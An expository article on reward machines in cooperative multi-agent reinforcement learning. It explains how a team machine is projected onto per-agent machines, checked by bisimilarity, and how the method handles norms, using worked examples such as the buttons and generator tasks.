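# Reward machines for norms shared among several agents

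## Reward machines, teams and norms: the basic notions

A reward machine is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. It reads high-level events, such as "the agent has the coffee", and outputs a reward on each transition. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A reward machine lets a designer reward an agent for a sequence of events, not only for a single step. Researchers proposed reward machines for single agents in 2018 and have since used them to describe the work of teams.

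The steps of a team task usually have an order, as when one member must open a door before another can carry a box through. Many social rules also involve order, such as returning a book after borrowing it or waiting to drive on until a crossing is clear. Reward machines are automata, which express this kind of order well, so they are a plausible format for norms that several artificial agents share. However, most of the published work concerns cooperative tasks, and applying it to norms takes some care.

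### What a reward machine is

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which has a set of environment states S and a set of actions A. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a numerical reward r(s, a, s′), where r is the reward function. A discount factor γ, at most 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each state, that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, neither the next state nor the reward depends on earlier states or actions.

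Many sensible rewards break that condition. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office in a grid-shaped building without stepping on any decorations. The agent should get a reward for reaching the office only if it has the coffee, but its position is the same either way. Their reward machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent reaches the coffee. In u₁, reaching the office ends the task and gives a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the episode with no reward.

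Formally, a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, Σ, δ, σ⟩, where:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the initial one;
- Σ is a finite set of events;
- δ is the transition function, which gives the next machine state δ(u, e) when event e occurs in state u;
- σ is the reward output, which gives a number σ(u, u′) for the transition from u to u′.

This version comes from *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which adapted the format to teams. In the general version of Toro Icarte and colleagues, each machine state outputs a whole reward function, and they call a machine that outputs plain numbers "simple". Their machines also read the full set of propositions that are true at a given moment, while the team version reads one event at a time. Neary and colleagues regard that change as minor, since a designer can always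 define a combination of propositions as an event. They also let δ be a partial function, so an event may cause no transition in some states.

A labelling function L maps positions and moves in the environment to the events that the machine takes as input. Toro Icarte and colleagues define L on a whole step (s, a, s′). Neary and colleagues define it on the environment state and the machine's current state, so the same positions can produce an event at one stage of a task and none at another. Their machine processes simultaneous events one at a time, in no particular order.

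A reward machine responds only to the events that the labelling function L outputs, so a rule about something L does not detect has no effect on any agent's reward.

The finite number of states also limits what a reward machine can express. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a reward machine can distinguish between histories only by properties that regular expressions can describe. These include loops, sequences, conditions and safety constraints, but not counting, without an upper limit, how many times the agent has reached some state. A machine can express a rule such as "no more than three visits" if the designer gives each number its own state.

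### Why ordinary Q-learning still works

Standard learning algorithms assume the Markov condition, which fails over environment states alone when the reward depends on history. The agent can still use these algorithms if it bases its choices on the pair (s, u), where s is the environment state and u is the machine state. The reward depends on the past only through u, so the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process over these pairs. When the agent takes action a, the pair (s, u) moves to (s′, u′) with probability p(s′ | s, a) if the machine goes from u to u′ on the label L(s, a, s′), and with probability 0 otherwise.

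Q-learning, one of the oldest algorithms in the field, then applies with almost no change. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, u, a), each of which stands for the discounted reward it can expect if it takes action a in that situation and acts optimally afterwards. After every step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a) ]

Here r is the machine's output, α is a learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available next.

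The extra index lets the table hold a separate value for the same step in each machine state. Suppose the agent stands next to the office, the coffee is four steps from the office, moves never fail and γ is 0.9. When the machine is in u₁, stepping into the office is worth 1. In u₀, the same step brings no reward, and the agent can then do no better than walk four steps to the coffee and four back. The reward arrives on the ninth step and is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. A table indexed by position alone has a single entry for both cases, which would drift towards a mixture of the two values that depends on how often the agent arrives with coffee.

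The agent can also learn more from each step because it has the machine's full description. For any move, it can work out which reward and next machine state would have followed from every other machine state, and update all of those entries at once. An agent that enters the office too early therefore still learns the route there, which it will need later. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that this method, with tables, converges to an optimal policy if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. Their original algorithm from 2018, Q-learning for reward machines, keeps a separate table for each machine state and makes the same updates. Deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network, can reuse experience in the same way but lack this guarantee.

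### Several learners at once

A cooperative Markov game is the team version of a Markov decision process. With n agents, it is a tuple ⟨S₁, …, Sₙ, A₁, …, Aₙ, p, R, γ⟩. Each agent i has its own local states Sᵢ and actions Aᵢ. A joint state lists one local state per agent, a joint action lists one action per agent, and p gives the probability of each next joint state. R is a single reward function that all the agents share. *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) replaces R with a reward machine, and a team policy then maps the joint state and the machine state to a joint action.

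A designer could in principle treat the team as one large agent and run Q-learning on the whole, but the table of values quickly becomes too large. On a ten-by-ten grid with five possible moves, one agent needs 100 × 5 = 500 table entries for each machine state. Three agents together need 100³ × 5³, or 125 million, and a machine with eight states brings the total to about a billion. Neary and colleagues estimated roughly two billion values for three agents, and therefore tested the central learner only on a task with two. With ten agents on the same grid, the table would have about 10²⁷ entries per machine state. A central learner also requires every agent to communicate with a controller at every time step, which may be impractical even when there is enough memory.

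The opposite approach lets each agent learn for itself and treat its teammates as part of the environment. The tables stay small, but the environment now changes as the teammates learn. Suppose an agent must walk through a door that a teammate opens. Early in training the teammate moves more or less at random, the door is usually shut, and the agent learns a low value for walking towards it. Once the teammate has learned to open the door, the same walk earns a high reward and the old estimate is wrong. The agent's new behaviour in turn changes which actions earn the teammate a reward. This problem, called non-stationarity, undermines the convergence proof for Q-learning, which assumes that every experience comes from the same fixed transition probabilities.

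The agents would have to coordinate even if they were not learning, because whether one agent's action is correct can depend on what the others do. Neary and colleagues address this by deriving an individual machine for each agent from the team machine and training the agents separately.

### The buttons task

The running example in Neary and colleagues' paper has three agents, A1, A2 and A3, on a ten-by-ten grid. The team's task is to get A1 to a goal location. A red region blocks A1's path, a yellow region blocks A2's and a green region blocks A3's. Each region opens when the button of the same colour is pressed. A single agent can press the yellow or green button, but the red button works only while two agents stand on it together.

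These constraints determine the plan. A1 presses yellow, which lets A2 through to green. A2 presses green, which lets A3 through to join A2 on red. While both are on red, A1 can cross the red region and reach the goal. Later studies have adopted the task as a benchmark, including *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) and work by Varricchione and colleagues.

The team machine has eight states, u₀ to u₇, and eight events. Three events are presses of the yellow, green and red buttons, four record A2 or A3 stepping onto or off the red button, and the last is A1 reaching the goal. A successful run goes as follows.

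| Event | Transition | Situation afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow pressed | u₀ to u₁ | A2 can cross the yellow region | 0 |
| Green pressed | u₁ to u₂ | A3 can cross the green region | 0 |
| A2 on red | u₂ to the state for "A2 alone on red" | Red region still closed | 0 |
| A3 on red | to u₅ | Both agents on the button | 0 |
| Red pressed | u₅ to u₆ | A1 can cross the red region | 0 |
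| Goal | u₆ to u₇ | Task complete | 1 |

Neary and colleagues give this sequence as one that completes the task, and say that a run stopping once A2 is on red receives a reward of 0. Since the machine gives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, a team policy's expected undiscounted reward is the probability that the team succeeds.

A2 and A3 can step onto the red button in either order. The machine passes through a different intermediate state in each case but reaches u₅ either way. If either agent steps off before the red button registers, the machine moves back. Events that occur out of order cause no transition. For example, the goal event has no effect in u₁.

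Varricchione and colleagues illustrate the labelling function with a single step. A1 stands at position (1, 0) and moves right while the other two agents stay where they are. If the move succeeds, A1 lands on the yellow button at (2, 0), and the label for that step has one entry, which records that "yellow pressed" has become true. Their labels list only changes, so a step that alters nothing relevant gets an empty label. They also set the chance that a move goes astray at 20%, against 2% in the original experiments, which matters when comparing results across the two papers.

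Neary and colleagues assume that each agent moves according to its own local probabilities, independently of the others, so that p is a product of one factor per agent. Taken literally, this assumption cannot hold in the example, where one agent's press decides whether another can walk through a region. The dependence has to be represented elsewhere, most naturally in the machine state, which records the presses.

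The events also differ in whether they name an agent, as "A2 on red" does and "yellow pressed" does not. Alechina and Logan point out in their lecture slides, *MARL with Reward Machines*, that the transition function does not specify whether one agent or the group brings an event about, or which agent it is. This hardly matters for a task, since a button press counts the same whoever makes it, but it matters a good deal for a norm, because anyone enforcing a rule normally has to know whose act broke it.

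### Tasks, norms and conventions

A task is a result to bring about, such as getting A1 to the goal. A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits behaviour and that an agent can violate. For example, drivers must stop at a red light. A convention is a way to coordinate that a group has settled on from several that would work equally well, such as driving on the left rather than the right.

Authors differ on whether a convention carries sanctions. In *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards*, a simulation study of self-driving cars at a junction, Abeywickrama, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) first distinguish norms from conventions by punishment. They say that a norm imposes an obligation and violating it risks a penalty, whereas a convention is merely expected behaviour. They add that much of the literature uses the two words interchangeably, and they later use "norm"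 for behaviour that nobody punishes. Driving on the left is a textbook convention, yet drivers in Britain can be punished for ignoring it. It seems more useful to define a convention by the arbitrariness of the choice and leave sanctions open, so that a convention can also become a norm once the group obliges its members to follow it.

Abeywickrama and colleagues also distinguish between norms that a central authority prescribes and norms that emerge as agents interact. A hand-written reward machine encodes prescribed norms, but it can still allow conventions to emerge. In the buttons task, the reward is the same whether A2 or A3 steps onto red first. If the agents fall into the habit of letting A2 go first, they have a convention that the team machine does not require.

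The team machine contains no norm in the full sense either. Suppose the group held that A2 must not leave the red button once A3 has joined it. Under the existing machine, A2 can step off and back on again, and the team loses only time. The machine for the coffee task comes closer, because breaking a decoration is possible but unwanted, and doing so ends the episode and forfeits the reward. But in that task only the agent that breaks the decoration is penalized. In a team with a single shared reward, all three agents would lose the reward for one agent's misstep.

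## Splitting a team machine into one machine per agent

The team machine for the buttons task reads eight events, but no agent needs all of them. After A1 presses the yellow button, it has nothing to do until the red region opens, and it doesn't need to know which teammate reached the red button first. Neary and colleagues therefore derive a smaller machine for each agent by projection, which merges the team-machine states that the agent cannot tell apart.

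### Local event sets

The designer first gives each agent i a local event set Σᵢ, a subset of the team machine's events Σ. It contains the events the agent can observe or that someone tells it about. Every event must belong to at least one agent's set. In this setting, an agent sees its own position but not its teammates' positions, so its local event set determines what it can learn about the rest of the team.

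| Agent | Local event set | Its view of a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | yellow pressed, red pressed, goal | yellow, red, goal |
| A2 | yellow pressed, green pressed, A2 on red, A2 off red, red pressed | yellow, green, A2 on red, red |
| A3 | green pressed, A3 on red, A3 off red, red pressed | green, A3 on red, red |

The right-hand column shows the team's sequence of six events with every event outside the agent's set deleted. If ξ is the sequence so far and e is the next event, then Pᵢ(ξe) = Pᵢ(ξ)e if e is in Σᵢ, and Pᵢ(ξe) = Pᵢ(ξ) if it is not. The empty sequence stays empty.

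Neary and colleagues chose A1's set because A1 has access to the yellow button, must know when the red one has been pressed, and should end up at the goal. They leave out green because, for A1, it is only a step on the way to red. Three of the eight events are shared: yellow belongs to A1 and A2, green to A2 and A3, and red to all three agents. Each of the other five belongs to a single agent.

### The merging rules

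Projection groups the states of the team machine into classes. It uses the smallest equivalence relation ∼ᵢ on the states that obeys two rules:

- Hidden events: if an event outside Σᵢ leads from u to u′, then u ∼ᵢ u′.
- Visible events: if u ∼ᵢ v, and the same event in Σᵢ leads from u to u′ and from v to v′, then u′ ∼ᵢ v′.

An equivalence relation is transitive, so if u is equivalent to v and v to w, all three states are in the same class. "Smallest" means that two states share a class only if the rules require it.

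The procedure first puts any two states connected by a hidden event in the same class. It then finds a class from which the same visible event leads to two different classes, merges those two, and repeats this step until no such class remains. The procedure must end because each merge reduces the number of classes by one.

The classes then become the states of the individual machine, and the rest of its definition follows from the team machine:

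- The initial state is the class that contains u₀.
- Event e leads from class C to class D if it leads from at least one state in C to a state in D.
- A class is final if it contains at least one final state of the team machine, meaning a state in which the task is complete.
- The reward is 1 on a move from a non-final class to a final one, and 0 on every other move.

The reward rule works because Neary and colleagues consider only team machines that give a single reward of 1 on completion. It does not cover penalties. If a team machine deducted a point for some transition, merging could combine that transition with one that carries no penalty, and no single number would be right for both. Projecting a norm with sanctions therefore requires a further rule for this case.

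### A1's machine, step by step

Five of the eight events are hidden from A1: the green press, and the arrivals and departures of A2 and A3 at the red button. The green press leads from u₁ to u₂. From there, an arrival leads to u₃ or u₄, the two states in which one agent is alone on the red button. The other agent's arrival then leads to u₅. Hidden events merge the states they connect, so u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄ and u₅ form one class, and the departures only lead back to states in that class.

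No hidden event enters or leaves u₀, u₆ or u₇, so each of them stays by itself. The rule for visible events has nothing to add. The only visible event that leaves the large class is the red press, which occurs in u₅ and leads to u₆. The result has four states:

{u₀} → yellow → {u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄, u₅} → red → {u₆} → goal → {u₇}

A1 is to press yellow, wait for red and go to the goal, and it receives its reward of 1 on the last transition.

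The machines for A2 and A3 are built the same way. A2 cannot see A3's arrivals and departures or the goal event. Its machine has five states: before yellow, before green, off the red button, on the red button, and red pressed. If A2 steps off the button too early, its machine goes back one state. A3 cannot see yellow, so u₀ and u₁ merge and its machine has four states: before green, off the red button, on the red button, and red pressed.

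A2 and A3 receive their reward when the red button registers, although the team machine outputs 0 at that point. The goal event is hidden from them, so u₆ and u₇ merge into one class, which is final because it contains u₇. The task therefore ends for A2 and A3 before A1 starts its last walk.

The smaller machines also keep each agent's table small. With 500 entries per machine state, the three agents need 2,000, 2,500 and 2,000 entries, or 6,500 in total. Neary and colleagues estimated that a central learner would need roughly two billion.

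### When visible events force a merge

With the published event sets, the buttons task never needs the rule for visible events, but a task in *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues, 2025) does. Two agents have to start a generator during a flood. Agent 1 closes a leaking pipe and unlocks a door, in either order. Agent 2 waits until the door is unlocked and then powers the generator. If agent 1 has already closed the pipe, the team gets a reward of 1. Otherwise, the team machine enters an unsafe state from which no reward is possible.

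Agent 2's set contains the door and generator events but not the pipe event. The hidden pipe event connects "door open, pipe leaking" to "door open, pipe closed", so these two states merge. The generator event leads from one of them to the unsafe state and from the other to success, so the rule for visible events merges the unsafe state with success. The merged class is final because it contains a final state, so agent 2's machine outputs 1 whether or not the room is flooding.

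Read as a norm, the team machine forbids any agent to power the generator before the pipe is closed. Agent 2 is the only agent that could break this prohibition, but its individual machine does not include it. Adding the pipe event to agent 2's event set would restore the prohibition, because agent 2 would then see every event, no states would merge, and its individual machine would be the same as the team machine. A separate check of all the individual machines together is needed to determine whether they still preserve the team's task despite such a loss.

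Projection comes from control theory, where an earlier version lacked the rule for visible events that causes the trouble here. *Synchronized Task Decomposition for Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (Karimadini and Lin, 2009) assumes that an agent cannot observe events outside its set, and merges only the states that those events connect. In the generator task, this would keep success and the unsafe state apart, but the generator event would then lead from one class to two. *Fault-tolerant Cooperative Tasking for Multi-agent Systems* (2011) gives a similar example, in which a deterministic team automaton has a nondeterministic projection. A learning agent cannot use such a machine without changes, because it does not determine the next state or the reward. The rule for visible events restores a single next state but loses a distinction that may matter.

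### How much merging throws away

Neary and colleagues describe the states in a class as indistinguishable to the agent, and Corazza and colleagues read them the same way. This is a good guide but slightly too strong, because a class can contain states that the agent can tell apart. Suppose an agent sees whether a parcel arrives by the front door or the back door. A teammate then signs for it out of the agent's sight, and the team machine goes to the same "signed" state in either case. The rule for hidden events merges both "arrived at the front" and "arrived at the back" with "signed", so all three end up in one class. The agent saw which door it was, but its machine no longer records this. If the team machine has a transition for inspecting a parcel only after a back-door delivery, the individual machine has one after a delivery to either door.

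An exact record would track the set of team states compatible with everything the agent has seen. The number of such sets can grow exponentially with the number of team states; eight states have 255 non-empty subsets. Merging avoids this growth, since an individual machine never has more states than the team machine.

The computation is manageable. Neary and colleagues cite a 1998 algorithm that runs in O(|U|⁷|Σᵢ|² + |U|⁵|Σᵢ| + |U|⁴) time, where |U| is the number of team-machine states and |Σᵢ| is the number of events in the agent's set. Doubling the number of states multiplies the leading term by 128. For A1, with eight states and three events, the expression comes to about 19 million.

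That figure describes how the amount of computation grows, not the number of operations, and the bound looks loose. Neary and colleagues note that at most |U| merging steps are necessary after the hidden events. A program could store one successor per visible event for each class and compare these successors whenever it merges two classes. For A1, that means at most seven merges with three comparisons each, after one pass through the transitions. The size of the team machine is likely to be a bigger problem, because someone has to write the machine.

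### Waiting for teammates without naming them

A1's machine does not represent A2 or A3. It has a single state between the yellow and red buttons, which covers everything from A2 setting out for the green button to A2 and A3 both standing on the red one. If the designer replaced those two agents with one heavier robot, or added three more buttons to their part of the task, A1's machine would stay the same. Neary and colleagues regard this as a strength because A1's high-level behaviour is correct with respect to the team task regardless of how A2 and A3 behave.

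A1's machine still depends on its teammates' steps. In the team machine, the red press has an effect only in u₅, after yellow, green and two arrivals. In A1's machine, it has an effect anywhere in the large class, because the class has the transition if any one of its states does. A1's machine therefore leaves the other two machines to enforce the order of those earlier steps. A1 also cannot tell from its machine whether a teammate is slow or has stopped working, or which of the two is responsible for a delay. If a norm required A2 to reach the button promptly, A1 could not detect a breach from its own machine.

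### A duty that disappears

Neary and colleagues also consider what happens if the designer leaves yellow out of A1's set. The yellow press then becomes a hidden event. It leads from u₀ to u₁, so u₀ joins the large class and the machine shrinks to three states:

{u₀, u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄, u₅} → red → {u₆} → goal → {u₇}

A1's machine now requires it only to wait for red and go to the goal, so an agent that learns from this machine has no reason to press yellow. A2 then stays behind the yellow region, nobody presses green, and the red press A1 is waiting for never happens.

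Yellow is still the first transition in A2's machine, so the requirement that yellow come before green remains, and only A1's duty to bring it about has gone. With the original event sets, the machines of A1 and A2 both begin with a transition on yellow. A1 has to press the button and A2 has to wait for that, but the two transitions look the same in this format. The difference lies in the labelling function, which outputs "yellow pressed" when A1 is on the button. The team machine's transition function already left out which agent causes an event, and projection does not add that information.

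Neary and colleagues close part of this gap with a separate condition. Each event must be controlled by at least one agent that has it in its local event set, meaning that the event can occur only when that agent is in certain local states. If yellow is left out of A1's set, the condition fails, because only A2 has yellow in its set but whether yellow occurs depends on where A1 stands. A designer who checked only that every event belongs to some agent's set would miss this mistake.

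### Who knows what

A local event set thus lists both what the agent contributes, such as yellow for A1, and what the agent has to be told, such as red for A1. Corazza and colleagues do not separate the two when they describe agent 2's set as its capabilities "to observe the door being unlocked" and to power the generator. The difference is important for a norm because an agent may need to know about an act that it has no duty to perform, and the set alone does not show which acts are the agent's duty.

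In choosing an agent's event set, the designer also decides how much that agent knows. If A1's set contained all eight events, no states would merge, and A1 would have to be told of every step that A2 and A3 take onto or off the button. If it contained only the goal event, u₀ to u₆ would merge, and A1's machine would contain only the instruction to reach the goal, with no sign that A1 must first wait for red. Adding green to the published set would split u₁ from the rest of the large class. This would give A1 a fifth machine state and 500 more table entries, although A1 would still have nothing to do but wait.

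Smaller event sets also mean fewer messages and more privacy, which Corazza and colleagues give as reasons for training agents separately. The designer of a shared rule has to weigh these benefits against the duties and prohibitions that each agent's machine must still contain. Neary and colleagues leave the choice of event sets to the designer, but later methods search for them automatically.

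## When the individual machines together mean the same as the team machine

When projection drops part of the team's rule from one agent's machine, as in the generator task, a teammate's machine may still contain that part. Neary and colleagues therefore combine the individual machines into one and compare the result with the team machine.

### Parallel composition

Suppose two agents have to finish a shelf. Agent 1 sands it, agent 2 paints it, and the team gets a reward of 1 only if the sanding comes first. The team machine has three states:

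bare → sand → sanded → paint → finished

If each agent observes only its own act, projection gives two machines with two states each. Agent 1's machine goes from "not sanded" to "sanded", and agent 2's goes from "not painted" to "painted".

The parallel composition of two machines tracks both at once. In the version that Neary and colleagues use, it works as follows:

- A state is a pair (u₁, u₂), with one state from each machine. The initial state is the pair of initial states.
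- An event in both agents' event sets can occur only if both machines have a transition for it, and then both move.
- An event in only one agent's set moves that agent's machine and leaves the other where it is.
- A pair is final if both of its members are final, and the reward is 1 on entering a final pair.

A designer can add further machines one at a time, and the order makes no difference.

For the shelf, the composition has four states. Sanding and painting can occur in either order, and both orders end in the final pair, so the composition rewards painting a bare shelf and sanding it afterwards. The team machine has no transition for painting a bare shelf.

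If agent 2 observes the sanding too, its machine becomes identical to the team machine, and "sand" becomes a shared event. The composition has 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of states, but only three can occur, because sanding moves both machines and agent 2's machine has a transition for painting only after that.

### Bisimilarity

Two machines are bisimilar if their states correspond in the following way:

- The two initial states correspond.
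- A final state corresponds only to final states.
- If two states correspond and one has a transition on some event, the other has a transition on the same event, and the next states correspond as well.

The shelf example passes this test when agent 2 can observe the sanding. It fails when each agent observes only its own act, because the composition can then start with painting, which the team machine doesn't allow. The two machines can differ in size. For example, a machine with two identical "finished" states is bisimilar to an otherwise identical machine with one.

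The definition doesn't mention rewards because the final states determine the rewards in these task machines. For machines with fines, the definition would also have to require that matching transitions carry the same reward.

### The decomposition theorem

Let R be the team machine and R₁, …, Rₙ its projections, with every event in at least one agent's set. Write R(ξ) = 1 if the event sequence ξ completes the task, and Pᵢ(ξ) for agent i's view of ξ. Neary and colleagues prove that if R is bisimilar to the parallel composition of R₁, …, Rₙ, then for every sequence ξ:

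R(ξ) = 1 if and only if Rᵢ(Pᵢ(ξ)) = 1 for every agent i.

In the proof, the team machine and the composition start in their initial states and receive the same sequence ξ. They are in corresponding states after each event, so one ends in a final state exactly when the other does. The composition's state is a list with one entry per agent. Agent i's entry changes only on events in its own set, so it ends as the state that agent i's machine reaches on Pᵢ(ξ). The list is final only if every entry is final.

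One direction of the theorem holds without any check. If a sequence completes the team task, each agent's view of it completes that agent's part, since the last class each agent reaches contains a final team state. Karimadini and Lin (2011), in *Cooperative Tasking for Deterministic Specification Automata*, prove a similar result in control theory, that the composition can always follow what the team automaton does. A split can therefore lose a prohibition and allow too much, but it doesn't make a successful team run count as a failure.

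The published theorem also states that every individual machine outputs 0 when the team task is incomplete, which is too strong. If a run of the buttons task stops just after the red press, A2 and A3 have already received their rewards but A1 has not. The correct conclusion is that at least one agent's part is incomplete.

The buttons task passes the check. Its individual machines have four, five and four states, which gives 80 combinations. Only eight of these can occur, and they match the eight states of the team machine one to one.

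Neary and colleagues also derive limits on the team's chance of success. Let V be the probability that the team completes its task, and Vᵢ the probability that agent i completes its part while the whole team acts together. If the agents also synchronise on shared events and the labelling function splits correctly among them, then:

max{0, V₁ + … + Vₙ − (n − 1)} ≤ V ≤ min{V₁, …, Vₙ}

If three agents each succeed 95% of the time, the team succeeds between 85% and 95% of the time. With ten agents at 90% each, the lower limit is 0. Each Vᵢ refers to behaviour in the team, so success rates from separate training with simulated teammates cannot simply be substituted for the Vᵢ.

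### The cost of the check

For the comparison, Neary and colleagues suggest the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, a standard test of whether two deterministic automata accept the same sequences. It takes O(|Σ|(|U| + |Uₚ|)) time, where |Σ| is the number of events, |U| the number of team-machine states and |Uₚ| the number of states in the composition. For the buttons task, with all 80 combinations included, this is 8 × (8 + 80) = 704.

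Composing the individual machines is the step that takes the most computation. If ten agents each have a five-state machine, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations of states, although a program can skip those that never occur. The designer runs the check once, before training.

This fast test relies on the rule for visible events. *Fault-tolerant Cooperative Tasking for Multi-agent Systems* points out that in the older form of projection, which lacks that rule, the composition may accept the same sequences as the team automaton without being bisimilar to it.

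### Why the generator task fails

In the generator task of Corazza and colleagues, agent 1 closes the pipe (P) and opens the door (D), and agent 2 observes D and powers the generator (G). Agent 1's machine outputs 1 once P and D have both occurred, in either order. Agent 2's machine outputs 1 when G follows D.

Given the sequence D, G, P, the team machine moves on D to the state in which the door is open and the pipe still leaks. G then moves it to the unsafe state, and P can't move it out. Agent 1's view is D, P and agent 2's is D, G, so both individual machines output 1 while the team machine outputs 0.

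| Sequence | Agent 1's view | Agent 2's view | Individual outputs | Team output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, D, G | P, D | D, G | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| D, P, G | D, P | D, G | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| D, G, P | D, P | D, G | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| D, G | D | D, G | 0 and 1 | 0 |

Composing the two agents' machines shows where the error is. Agent 1's machine has four states and agent 2's has three, but only six of the twelve pairs can occur. These correspond to the six states of the team machine, and all but one of the transitions match. In the pair that corresponds to the unsafe state, agent 1's machine still has a transition for P, which leads to the final pair. In the composition, closing the pipe late therefore counts as undoing the damage.

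Each agent has the same view of D, P, G as of D, G, P, so no pair of machines that read only these views can reward one sequence and not the other, however their states are merged. The designer must either change what the agents observe or show that the troublesome sequence can't occur.

### Conditions from control theory

Karimadini and Lin show how to find the cause without building the composition. They prove that four conditions on the team automaton and the event sets are together necessary and sufficient for splitting the automaton among any finite number of agents.

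One condition requires that, whenever a state allows a choice between events e₁ and e₂, either some agent's set contains both events or they can occur in either order from that state. Another requires the same for two successive events, and adds that if no agent's set contains both, the same continuations must be possible after either order. The remaining two conditions cover agents that synchronise on a shared event while following different branches of the task, and individual automata that have more than one next state for the same event.

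The generator task violates the condition on choices. When the door is open and the pipe is leaking, both P and G are possible. Agent 1 does not observe G, and agent 2 does not observe P. P can come before G but not after it, since nothing follows G. The designer therefore needs to put both P and G in one agent's set.

However, the conditions concern only which sequences are possible, not which ones earn a reward. Suppose the team machine had one more state, "pipe closed too late", which it enters from the unsafe state when P occurs. D, G, P would then be a possible sequence, and the task would satisfy all four conditions. The team would still get no reward for it, but both individual machines would output 1. A machine for norms has to represent violations as possible, so the designer should use a check that also compares final states, as Neary and colleagues' check does.

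How much computation the conditions save also depends on the task. For n agents, Karimadini and Lin estimate that a direct comparison takes about |Q|²ⁿ × |E| steps and that checking their conditions takes about |Q′|²ⁿ × |E|³. |Q| is the number of states, |E| is the number of events, and |Q′| is the total number of states in the two longest branches. They expect |Q′| to be much smaller than |Q| in practice. In the buttons task, the two longest branches have seven states each, so |Q′| is 14, while |Q| is only eight.

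### Using knowledge about the environment

Corazza and colleagues solve the problem by observing that the sequence D, G, P can't occur on their map, because a one-way ramp keeps agent 1 from returning to the pipe once it has opened the door. An expert can state that P never comes after D in temporal logic as G(D → G(¬X P)), where the operator G means "at every point from here on" and X means "at the next step".

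Corazza and colleagues draw such statements as a causal diagram and convert it into an automaton C. In this task, C has three states. It starts in the first, moves to the second on D, and moves to the third if P then occurs. C never leaves the third state, which stands for an impossible history and is not accepting.

The relaxed criterion compares the two sides only after composing each with C:

R ∥ C is bisimilar to (R₁ ∥ … ∥ Rₙ) ∥ C

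The symbol ∥ stands for parallel composition. On D, G, P, the last event takes C into its third state on both sides. A pair of states is final only if both states are, so neither side gives a reward and the two sides no longer differ. The sequence D, P, G also loses its reward on both sides, but this doesn't matter because that sequence can't occur either. If C is true of the environment, the theorem then holds for every sequence that can occur, with the same limits on the team's success.

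A task that passes the strict criterion also passes the relaxed one. If the states of the team machine and the composition correspond, they still correspond after we add the current state of C to each, because both copies of C read the same events and so are always in the same state.

The relaxed criterion is reliable only if C allows every history that can happen. C may also allow histories that can't. An automaton that excluded every history would remove all rewards from both sides, so every task would pass. If someone later builds a staircase next to the ramp, the check still gives the same answer, but the guarantee no longer holds.

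Even with a correct C, the guarantee covers only the success of the whole team. In the last row of the table, agent 1 opens the door and leaves the pipe leaking. Agent 2 powers the generator in a flooded room and receives its reward of 1. The failure shows up only in agent 1's missing reward, so compliance with the prohibition depends on agent 1 closing the pipe first.

Anyone who implements the check must also decide what a missing transition means. Under Neary and colleagues' definition, a shared event can't occur if one of the machines has no transition for it. Corazza and colleagues let the machine that has a transition move alone. Their version allows C to read P even after the team machine has reached the unsafe state. The relaxed check needs this to treat both sides alike.

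However, the strict check fails when the same version is applied literally to the buttons task. If green is the first event, A3's machine advances while A2's machine and the team machine stay in their initial states. The sequence green, A3 on red, yellow, green, A2 on red, red, goal then completes all three individual machines but not the team machine. This sequence can't occur on the map, because A2 can't reach the green button before the yellow one is pressed, but the strict criterion doesn't depend on the map.

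### What the experiments found

Corazza and colleagues tested the approach with Q-learning on three tasks. In 50 runs of the generator task, separately trained agents converged in about a tenth as many training steps as a central learner. The causal knowledge also helped the central learner.

Part of the gain comes from using the same knowledge a second time. Corazza and colleagues combine agent 1's machine with C and calculate the highest reward still available from each state. If agent 1 opens the door first, that reward is zero, so the training episode ends there, which saves training time.

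In the second task, also with 50 runs, two agents enter a laboratory after either a fire or a radioactive spill, each with 50% probability. Agent 1 can detect only heat and agent 2 only radiation, and both have to go to the right tool. The separately trained agents again learned from much less experience than the central learner. Here the experts needed one causal diagram to pass the check and another to shorten training.

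The third was a version of the buttons task with one-way doors. Corazza and colleagues ran the separate method ten times and the central learner twice. The central learner did not converge within a million steps. Its table was so large that they moved it to a machine with 515 GB of memory, while the other experiments ran on one with 6.9 GB.

These results support separate training and the use of causal knowledge to shorten it. They are weaker evidence for the relaxed criterion, which determines whether the team has a guarantee, not how fast its members learn. None of the three tasks covers the case where the expert's statement about the environment is wrong.

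### Telling the agents more

If a split fails, Neary and colleagues suggest adding events to the agents' sets and repeating the check, which will pass at the latest when one agent observes every event. In the generator task, agent 2 observes every event once P is added to its set. Its machine then grows from three states to six, which doubles its table, and agent 1 has to report the pipe as well as the door.

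Adding G to agent 1's set would also pass the check. Agent 1's machine would then be the team machine and would output 0 on D, G, P. Agent 2's machine would be unchanged and would still reward agent 2 for powering the generator during a flood. This repair can work because agent 1 controls the door and now has a reason to close the pipe before opening the door. If agent 2 had its own key, the check would still pass, but agent 1 could only observe the violation. Bisimilarity ensures that some agent's machine registers a breach, but that agent may not be the one that can prevent it.

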